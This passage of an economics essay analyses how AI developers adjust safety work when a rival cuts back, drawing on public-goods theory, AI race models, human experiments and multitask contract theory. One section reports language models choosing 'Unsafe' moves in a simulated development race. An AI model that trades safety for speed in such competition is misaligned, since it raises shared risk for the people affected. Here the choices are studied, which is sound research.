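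Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people fully offset changes in one another's contributions. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment on whether compulsory payments toward a public good displace voluntary ones completely, or only partly because people care about giving as such. Participants had to give up part of their money and could then give more voluntarily. The data were consistent with complete displacement in two of three comparisons, but displacement was only partial in the third. If a company's founders or staff similarly value doing safety work themselves, B's effort will depend less on A's than the theory predicts. B will then be less likely to free ride when A does more, but also less likely to compensate when A cuts back.

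### Replacement along a supply chain

Tsoy's model contains a response of this kind, but between an AI provider and the competing businesses that buy its AI, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first invests in safety training, which helps every business, and the businesses then negotiate their fees. Each business can then add its own safety training, which helps only that business, before they all compete for customers.

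Each business wants a certain level of safety training and adds whatever the provider leaves out. If that level is 10 and the provider's work is worth 6 to each business, each adds 4. If the provider cuts back to 4, each adds 6. Replacement is complete because every extra unit of training data costs a business the same, so V in the lecture notes' formula is zero. When the provider does more, the businesses do less, but Tsoy proves that the combined level never falls as a result.

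The businesses don't replace every cut. They add nothing when the provider's work is worth 12, and still add nothing if it falls to 11. Replacement can also be wasteful. When the provider's contribution drops from 6 to 4, ten businesses must each add 2 units, 20 in all, to replace the 2 units that the provider had supplied to all of them at once.

Tsoy extends the model to businesses with different costs and different desired levels of training, which respond differently to the same cut by the provider. Suppose one travel agency wants a level of 10, another wants 6, and the provider's contribution falls from 8 to 5. The first agency raises its own contribution from 2 to 5, which keeps its total at 10. The second raises its contribution from 0 to 1, but its total falls from 8 to 6. Its customers have less protection even though the agency has increased its own safety work.

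Tsoy finds that each competing business's safety investment is independent of its rivals', at least in the approximation that the paper uses, which assumes that AI gives no business enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The more exact profit formula implies that the investments are weak strategic substitutes, meaning that a business invests slightly more when its rivals invest less. Accidents raise the rivals' costs, so they sell less and the careful business sells more. Reducing its own accident costs per sale then saves it more in total.

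A and B are more like competing providers than competing travel agencies. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and argues that competition would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged. If so, A's cut wouldn't affect B. But the sketch depends on customers finding it hard to switch providers. The analysis also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. It also omits the effect that makes k positive in the first example, where B loses sales because careful testing delays a release.

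### Fixed steps, wrong beliefs and unequal developers

Developers in the first example can adjust their effort by any amount, but real safety work often comes in large pieces. A company might have to choose between no testing programme, a programme of size 4 and one of size 8. With k = 0, when A drops to 2, B's payoff is 46 at size 4 and 38 at size 8, so B stays at 4. Even if A stopped completely, sizes 4 and 8 would give B the same payoff. B also stays at 4 when k = 4 and A drops to 2, although it would cut to 3 if it could. An unchanged programme is therefore weak evidence about whether A's decision gave B a reason to do more safety work or less.

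B may also be wrong about what A has done. Suppose A withdraws a pledge but keeps its effort at 4, and B believes A has dropped to 2. With k = 0, B raises its effort to 5, so B's mistake increases the total safety effort to 9. With k = 4, B cuts its effort to 3, so A's withdrawal of the pledge reduces the total to 7 even though A's own effort is unchanged.

The reverse mistake is possible if A leaves its pledge in place but secretly drops to 2. B then stays at 4, for a total of 6. With k = 0, the secret cut does more damage than an open one, because B would have responded to an open cut by doing more, bringing the total to 7. With k = 4, the open cut does more damage, because B would have cut its effort too, leaving a total of 5. At least in the short run and with A's effort held fixed, making A's cut visible therefore helps only if B responds by doing more.

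Uncertainty makes B's response harder to predict. Barbieri and Malueg extend the 1986 model to contributors with private information, such as how much contributing costs them. They find that when an outside party provides some of the public good, voluntary contributions can fall by less than that amount, by exactly that amount, or by more. The partial replacement in the simple examples therefore doesn't always hold, even when safety is a pure public good.

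How much of a rival's cut a developer replaces also depends on its own cost of safety work. Suppose k = 0 and B's effort costs cb²/2, where c was 1 in the original example. B then replaces 1/(1 + c) of a cut by A. If B's costs are low, with c = 1/4, it replaces 80% of the cut, and if they are high, with c = 4, it replaces 20%. A rich developer with an experienced safety team might therefore replace most of a small developer's cut, while the small developer would replace little of the same cut by the rich one.

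Some developers may have no effort to cut. If A valued safety half as much as B, with 6 in place of 12 in its gains, A would do nothing and B would do 6. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's work showing that with many potential contributors, only the richest one gives. They also describe how the others can benefit from this. Suppose two non-contributors each give $1 to the only contributor, which spends part of the $2 on the public good. If that extra provision is worth more than $1 to each of them, all three are better off. In principle, small developers could similarly gain by paying a larger one to do safety research, though they would have to agree to pay together.

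Developers may also differ in how easily they lose customers. After A cuts its effort from 4 to 2, a developer whose customers have signed long contracts might have k = 0 and raise its effort to 5. Another, whose customers can switch within a day, might have k = 4 and lower its effort to 3. If each compared itself only with A, their average effort would still be 4, so their responses would not appear in an industry-wide average.

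## What race models and experiments find

In the one-input example, the single number k stood for everything B loses by being slower than A. Race models describe where that loss comes from. They assume that being first to develop some very capable kind of AI is worth a great deal, that safety work slows a developer down, and that a disaster at one developer also hurts the others.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain ground by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's capabilities. Each team decides only once, so none can respond to what another does.

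*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues, without a formal model, that a company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, if mutual caution brings large benefits, and if everyone suffers when nobody is careful. It also helps if a careful company loses little when a rival is careless and would gain little by becoming careless itself. Three economic working papers from 2026 express conditions like these as quantities.

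### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

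A much simpler contest with invented numbers shows one reason for this. Suppose the industry spends 50 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. If there are two equal firms and one moves a unit from safety to speed, its chance rises from 25/50 to 26/51, a gain of 0.98 percentage points. With five equal firms, the same move raises its chance from 10/50 to 11/51, a gain of 1.57 points. If only the winner's precautions matter, each firm's safety spending also does less when there are five firms, because the firm wins one race in five instead of one in two.

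Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the market is above the critical size, but with fewer competitors it can make AGI safer because firms put some of the extra resources into safety.

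The researchers also find that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In the simplified contest, if A cuts its speed spending from 25 to 10, an extra unit of speed spending raises B's chance of winning by 0.79 points instead of 0.98, so B has less reason to hurry. But B wouldn't necessarily speed up if A did. If A raises its speed spending from 25 to 40, the extra unit adds 0.93 points, still slightly less than 0.98. B's response to a rival's new safety pledge may therefore not predict how it responds when a rival withdraws one.

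### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that react to each other over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and may be more likely the further above the threshold the firm is.

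A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A firm can race by developing at speed 1, or pace by developing at speed g, which keeps it level with the threshold.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hazard is a constant 0.9 per unit of time whenever a firm is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. The table shows what each firm earns, per unit of its initial profit, if neither ever changes course.

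| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Pace | Race | 0.256 | 0.417 |
| Race | Race | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Both firms, A and B, prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But if A paces regardless of what B does, B does better by racing. A's restraint then doesn't reduce the risk, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Pacing can last only if B expects A to respond to racing. If A would start racing as soon as B did, B's payoff would be 0.345 from racing and 0.400 from continuing to pace.

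Fudenberg and Koh prove that the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of both pacing (0.5 in the example). If the hazard is below this, the firms can't sustain joint pacing, because either would do better by racing. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races (1 in the example). If the hazard is above this, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a leading firm would rather wait at the threshold until its rival catches up. When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single number, the "effective hazard", that summarises the whole race.

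Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and B's response to a slowdown by A depends on which one the firms are in. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the costs and dangers stay the same but the leader's expectations about its rival differ. In one case, the leader slows down until the rival catches up, expecting it to pace too, and both firms are then safe for good. In the other, the leader expects the rival to race whatever happens, so it races straight away, because its payoff is 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down first.

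Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### When capabilities stay hidden for a while

A firm can respond to racing only after noticing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between internal development and deployment. The rival can't see a new capability until the lag is over, and the capability doesn't affect profits or risk until then. B can therefore race in secret while A still believes both are pacing. The table uses their formula with the same numbers as before and assumes that A races permanently once it finds out.

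| Lag before A finds out | B's payoff from racing secretly | B's payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

In this example, pacing holds only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. A lag of that length lets B build a lead of about 0.3 units of capability. A can't close the gap afterwards because B is already going at full speed, and B's profits stay about 36% higher than they would be in a level race. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing to hold, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold with any lag.

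Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an organisation such as METR follow their research from inside. This seems to conflict with the 2016 model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities made teams more reckless. The results probably differ because the teams in that model decided only once, so they could use the knowledge to judge how much safety to sacrifice but not to deter one another.

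Capability is hidden in this model, and neither firm has safety work to cut because the threshold rises by itself, so the result applies to hidden safety work only by analogy. If A secretly moved safety staff to capability research, B might not notice until A's next models came out, and A would gain more the longer that took. The model doesn't cover a secret cut to safety work that leaves A's speed unchanged.

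### Three developers and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. Three developers go through a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. When all three race, they put 50% into research, the period takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

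A delay helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If one developer delays its arrival by a month, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by about 0.0275, which raises that developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%. The delay also lowers its payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25% lost from waiting and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. The developer therefore has no reason to change its speed. If all three developers delayed by a month together, the hazard would fall three times as far and nobody's odds would change, so each would lose only the 0.25% from waiting.

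A rule on research shared by all the developers, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would cut research to 0.06% of computing power, stretch the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%. The table shows how much of this a single developer can achieve.

| Research share of the developer that holds back | Rivals' research share in response | Risk if only it holds back | Risk if all three do |
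|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When A almost stops its research, B and C slow down from 50% to 35%. Each now has a roughly even chance of the prize, so each has more to lose in a disaster, and a month's lead is worth about 2.3% of its payoff instead of 2.5%. But they still compete with each other. A's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same restraint by all three would bring.

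Gan's formula also applies to a developer that speeds up, which is closer to withdrawing a safety pledge. If A went from 50% to the maximum of 95%, it would arrive about 3.4 months earlier and its chance of winning would rise from 33% to about 39%. A month's lead would still be worth about 2.5% to B, so B would hardly change its pace. In this baseline, the pressure on B comes mostly from having rivals at all, and a change in one rival's speed adds little.

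Gan then imposes a higher safety share on every developer. When 25% of computing power goes to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen to about 46% if the developers had kept their research at 50%, according to a calculation from Gan's equations. Instead they raise it to 75%, the most the safety share allows, because more safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. They take the extra computing power from customers, and the faster research cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. An inspector who checked only the safety share would therefore overestimate the benefit. Gan uses this result to judge the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

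Publishing capability research could slow the race as well. If every developer released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the incentive to race. Publishing might also help foreign competitors.

The model has substantial limits. Each developer chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react to events. Its payoff doesn't include revenue from customers, so Gan has to fix the safety share. Otherwise, a developer would move all its customers' computing power into safety, since this wouldn't reduce its payoff. The size of the results also depends on the scenario. If the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the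 takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50% research isn't an equilibrium, however important a head start is.

### Why the models predict different responses

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible slowdown by one developer makes its rivals slow down. Gan finds that rivals slow down partially, but shows that under other assumptions they would speed up. The rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a developer keeps if it survives without winning.

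If the prize is a small part of what B hopes to gain, B cares mostly about how much a month's lead changes its chance of winning. A lead matters most when that chance is near one in two. A's retreat raises B's chance from one in three towards one in two, so B speeds up. If the prize is most of what B hopes to gain, A's retreat makes B's expected payoff much larger. B then has more to lose in a disaster, so it slows down.

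For small changes among N equal developers, the switch comes when the prize is N(N − 2) times what each would keep anyway. This multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. So with only A and B in the race, B always follows a small slowdown or speedup by A. In Gan's baseline of three developers, the prize is exactly three times what each would keep anyway, so a small change by A has no effect on B. Only a large slowdown by A makes B slow down too.

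The two papers' different assumptions may explain most of the difference in their results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first, which corresponds to a large prize in Gan's model. They also let firms move resources from speed to safety, while Gan holds the safety share fixed.

Fudenberg and Koh's answer depends on a different assumption, that firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. B's choice today therefore depends on what it expects A to do tomorrow, and a voluntary agreement to pace can hold if each firm would punish the other for breaking it. In Gan's model, developers cannot punish each other, so a developer would gain by leaving such an agreement, and only a binding rule works. Real developers can respond to one another, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but their results depend on firms correctly recognising a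 rival's acceleration.

All three papers predict how fast B develops, but in none of them can B choose a hidden amount of safety work separately from its speed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spending on speed leaves less for safety, so a slower firm is also more careful. Gan fixes the safety share, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms do no safety work. The models therefore support the idea that racing can reduce safety work, but they don't show whether B's safety team would grow or shrink if A weakened a pledge and B kept its release dates.

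### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The table shows what a player earned from each round, in experimental currency.

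| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

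These payoffs give players a strong reason to match an unsafe rival. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player does best with a single Unsafe move, which wins the race and earns 103 on average, given the small chance of a setback. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player does best by also playing Unsafe every time, which ties the race and earns 27 on average. Any Safe move would lose the race and earn the player at most 16.6. The game's design thus makes Unsafe moves strategic complements, at least at this level of risk.

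Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They had expected people to play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict Unsafe moves either.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people in the other groups behaved. Its members played Unsafe in 64% of rounds after the first, compared with about 56% in each of the other groups. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe play was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

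The finding most relevant to A and B is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. It comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. In the fullest version of the regression, the figure was about 1.8 for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position.

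The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent matching may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks or had provoked each other earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as the causal effect of one move on the next.

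The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, players who had fallen behind played Unsafe more often, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The rival's last move predicts a player's choice more consistently than position does, although neither result was among the hypotheses the experiment was designed to test.

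The experiment also leaves out the shared hazard. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players had a competitive reason to copy a rival's Unsafe move but no reason to offset it by being safer themselves. Many did copy it, as the one-input example predicts for a large k, but the experiment doesn't show what people would do if a rival's Unsafe move also put their own earnings at risk.

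### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group that included both researchers, compared the human players with seven language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

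GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it behaves differently from people. The researchers measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on the gap between the players, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk. No single piece of information strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's moves.

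Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Showing a model how each move would affect its payoff, progress and risk raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%, although the rules hadn't changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small, and the newer models may understand the game better, but the models' choices are weak evidence about what a company would do. They are more useful as a warning that an AI agent's response to a rival can depend on which model it runs on and how the situation is described.

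### An experiment with a hidden input

In both experiments, players see their rival's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. Their own move is their only decision, and the rival sees it too. Because players make no hidden choices, the results can't show whether someone who copies a rival's Unsafe move in public does more or less for safety in private.

A new treatment could keep the open choice between Safe and Unsafe but also let each player buy protection that the rival never sees. The protection would lower the chance of a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings. To separate B's response to A's move from the history of the pair, a computer would sometimes replace A's move with a random one. Both players would know this could happen, but not in which rounds.

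The design would have to specify what the protection covers, because theory predicts opposite responses depending on the coverage. Suppose B has 100 units at stake and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A's chance is 10% after a Safe move and 30% after an Unsafe one, so the risk that at least one of them causes a disaster is 19% or 37%. Protection costs 0.6 units.

| What B's protection does | Value to B after A plays Safe | Value to B after A plays Unsafe |
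|---|---|---|
| Removes 2% of the joint risk | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Lowers B's own risk from 10% to 9.3% | 0.63 | 0.49 |

If protection works against disasters from either player, as a shared safety method might, B should buy it only after A plays Unsafe. If it works only against B's own accidents, B should buy it only after A plays Safe, because an Unsafe move by A makes B more likely to lose everything anyway. A player who bought more protection against their own accidents after an Unsafe move would be acting on something other than expected earnings, such as a sense of responsibility.

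In a comparison group, A would see what B buys. If B bought more protection there, some of its safety effort would be meant to influence A or to look good, and B would not make that effort unobserved. Another group could pay for protection from the same budget as speed, leaving a player who wanted to keep up with an Unsafe rival less to spend on safety.

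## How one developer divides effort between visible and hidden work

A real developer has to divide its staff and chips between safety work that outsiders can see and safety work that they can't, a choice that the race models leave out. Economists have studied a similar choice: how employees divide their effort among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them.

### Rewarding the work that an employer can measure

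Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over linking American schoolteachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating.

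The opponents' argument holds only if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may neglect quality, or wear out the machines if the employer checks quality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats another example from economists, in which a repair shop tempts mechanics to mislead customers about what needs repairing by paying them for completed repairs.

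Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate the best bonus for a measured task. If the employer can measure the task exactly, the best bonus per hour is P − Qd, where P is the value to the employer of another hour of measured work, Q is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra hour of measured work. d equals the amount by which an hour of measured work raises the marginal cost of unmeasured work, divided by the amount by which an hour of unmeasured work raises it.

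Suppose an hour of measured teaching is worth $40 to a school and an hour of unmeasured teaching is worth $60. If each extra measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one, the best bonus is 40 − 60 × 0.5 = $10. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −$20, a penalty for good results. Teachers could avoid the penalty by letting scores drop, so the school should pay no bonus, however reliable the tests are. But if drilling basic skills makes creative teaching easier, so that each measured hour adds half an unmeasured one, the best bonus is 40 + 60 × 0.5 = $70.

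Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why contracts for home improvements rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder with a bonus for speed would neglect both. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. The paper also cites research finding that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about firms' choice of contracts and doesn't show how salespeople divided their time.

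Developer B has no single employer, but customers, investors and regulators can reward safety work they see. If B's testers and researchers come from the same pool of staff, a larger reward for published tests may draw people away from hidden research. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for tasks that compete with it. Outsiders can't reward research they can't see, but they could lead B to do more of it by rewarding published tests less.

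### What pays for hidden work

B's published tests can win customers and may also affect what A does. A research project that nobody outside B knows about can't do either, so only its direct benefits can justify its cost. B might have fewer accidents, pay less in damages or make a more reliable product. It also gains if the work reduces a shared hazard, and its founders and staff may value the work for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. B may therefore do some hidden safety work even though outsiders don't reward it.

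In their theory, ownership also affects how much care people take. An independent contractor looks after his own equipment because he bears the loss if it wears out, while an employee using the company's equipment has less reason to. B's incentive to prevent an accident is like the contractor's if B would have to pay for the accident, and more like the employee's if the victims would be strangers who couldn't sue.

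Tsoy assumes that an AI provider faces no liability for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation from them, because it doesn't fully control how other businesses adapt and use its model. Under this assumption, the provider invests in safety only because those businesses will pay more for a safer model. By the same logic, if the businesses couldn't tell how much the provider had invested when they negotiated the fee, the provider would have no reason to invest. Real developers face some liability and damage to their reputations, which gives them a reason to do some hidden work.

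Hidden work can also earn an outside reward if its results become visible. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models a company that earns whatever the market believes its output is worth. The market learns about the output only through a rating based on a noisy indicator. The company can raise the indicator through productive effort or through window dressing, which raises it without improving the output. Effort that buyers never see therefore pays to the extent that it raises the indicator.

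For an AI developer, the number of everyday incidents could be such an indicator. Customers who relied on it would reward hidden work against wrong answers and leaked data quite well, but would hardly reward work against rare disasters, because they can't judge that risk from a clean record. Even where results become visible, the reward may come late. Safety research that improves the model after B's next one may impress nobody until B releases that model, as with new capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's race.

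Saeedi and Shourideh find that, under certain conditions, the welfare-maximizing rating hides differences at one end of the scale. Which end it hides depends partly on where the indicator reveals more about window dressing than about real effort. For example, if the highest test scores mostly reflected preparation for the test, a rating agency might report only that a developer had reached a certain mark, so that preparation beyond that mark would not improve its rating. The result assumes that an agency sees the indicator and commits in advance to a rating method, whereas AI developers publish many of their own results.

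### What B can infer from a withdrawn pledge

When A withdraws a pledge to test every model, B has to judge whether A is testing less or only promising less. The answer depends partly on how much A had to give up to make and keep the pledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of job applicants, in which education reveals ability without increasing it, provided that less able applicants find it sufficiently harder or more expensive to get. A pledge could similarly show that A is careful if careless developers would have to give up much more to make and keep it. If any developer, careful or careless, can make and drop a pledge without giving anything up, B learns little from either event.

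Suppose that 25% of developers in A's position are about to cut their testing, and that 90% of these withdraw their pledge first. Suppose also that 30% of the other developers withdraw theirs, perhaps on legal advice. Each group that withdraws makes up 22.5% of all the developers, so if A withdraws its pledge, B should put the chance that A is about to cut its testing at 50%. If an unnecessary withdrawal were more embarrassing and only 10% of the other developers made one, the chance would be 75%. These figures are invented, and B would have very little evidence for estimating the real ones.

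In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards but did weaken its commitments to future security. For example, protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states is now only among the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. A rival could reasonably expect Anthropic's present safety work to continue and its future work to be less ambitious than the old policy implied.

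Promising less may also lead a company to do less over time, because a pledge can affect its internal work. Anthropic (2026) says that its old policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, including more accurate classifiers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. If so, dropping a pledge could gradually reduce safety work without anyone deciding to cut it. Anthropic hopes to keep up the pressure by publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress against them. Its account of the old policy's effects is also a self-assessment, and nobody knows what safeguards it would have built without that policy.

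Withdrawing a pledge can also improve safety work. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability level, because that would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Without such consequences, a developer may find it easier to report worrying results. Its rivals might then mistake more candid testing for a decline in safety.

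### An example with two inputs

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the same cut by A can push B's hidden work up or down. B chooses an amount v of visible work and an amount h of hidden work. Each unit of visible work earns B a reward r from outsiders. Before B does any work, another unit of safety is worth x to it, and each unit that B supplies, whether visible or hidden, lowers this value by one. The two kinds of work cost v²/2 and h²/2, so each becomes more expensive as B does more of it. B's payoff is therefore

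rv + x(v + h) − (v + h)²/2 − v²/2 − h²/2.

B should add hidden work until the next unit is worth what it costs, so x − (v + h) = h. Visible work also earns the reward, so its condition is x + r − (v + h) = v. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v − h = r, which means B does r more units of visible work than of hidden work. Substituting v = h + r into the first equation gives h = (x − r)/3 and v = (x + 2r)/3.

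Suppose x is 9 and r is 3. B does 5 units of visible work and 2 of hidden work. A then cuts its visible work by 3 units. If A's work was also protecting B, the next unit of safety becomes worth 3 more to B, so x rises to 12. A's cut may also change what customers reward or how fast B has to move. The table shows B's best choice in each case, assuming B knows about the cut.

| What A's cut changes for B | x | r | Visible work | Hidden work | B's total | Change in A's and B's combined work |
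|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | – |
| Only the safety gap matters | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −1 |
| The reward also disappears | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| Standing out pays more | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Race pressure outweighs the gap | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Race pressure affects only testing | 12 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |

If only the safety gap matters, B adds one unit of each kind of work and so replaces two-thirds of A's cut. In the one-input example without race pressure, it replaces half. B replaces more here because it can spread the extra effort over two activities instead of pushing up the cost of one.

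The reward for visible work might disappear if customers had insisted on published tests only because every leading developer offered them. B then has no reason to favour visible work, so it does 4 units of each kind. Outsiders' loss of interest in visible work therefore reduces B's visible work and doubles its hidden work.

The reward for standing out grows if A's worried customers start looking for a developer that publishes its tests. When the reward doubles to 6, B raises its visible work from 5 to 8 units and makes up for all of A's cut. Its hidden work stays at 2, although the safety gap alone would have raised it to 3. If the reward rose to 12, B would stop its hidden work.

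Race pressure outweighs the gap if B needs its safety staff and chips to keep up with A's releases. In the table, each unit of safety work, visible or hidden, now costs B 6 in lost business, so x falls from 12 to 6 and B cuts both kinds. B's visible response resembles that of players who copied a rival's Unsafe move in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

If the pressure comes only from the time tests take, the lost business instead reduces the reward for visible work, from 3 to −3. B cuts its testing from 5 units to 2 and raises its hidden work from 2 to 5. Someone watching only the tests would see the largest fall in the table, but B's total effort is the same as before A's cut.

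Visible work drops from 5 to 4 both when the reward disappears and when race pressure outweighs the gap, but hidden work doubles in the first case and halves in the second. Since h = (x − v)/2, an outsider who knows v can't work out h without also knowing x, B's private view of how much another unit of safety is worth. More generally, A's cut raises B's hidden work whenever it raises x by more than it raises r.

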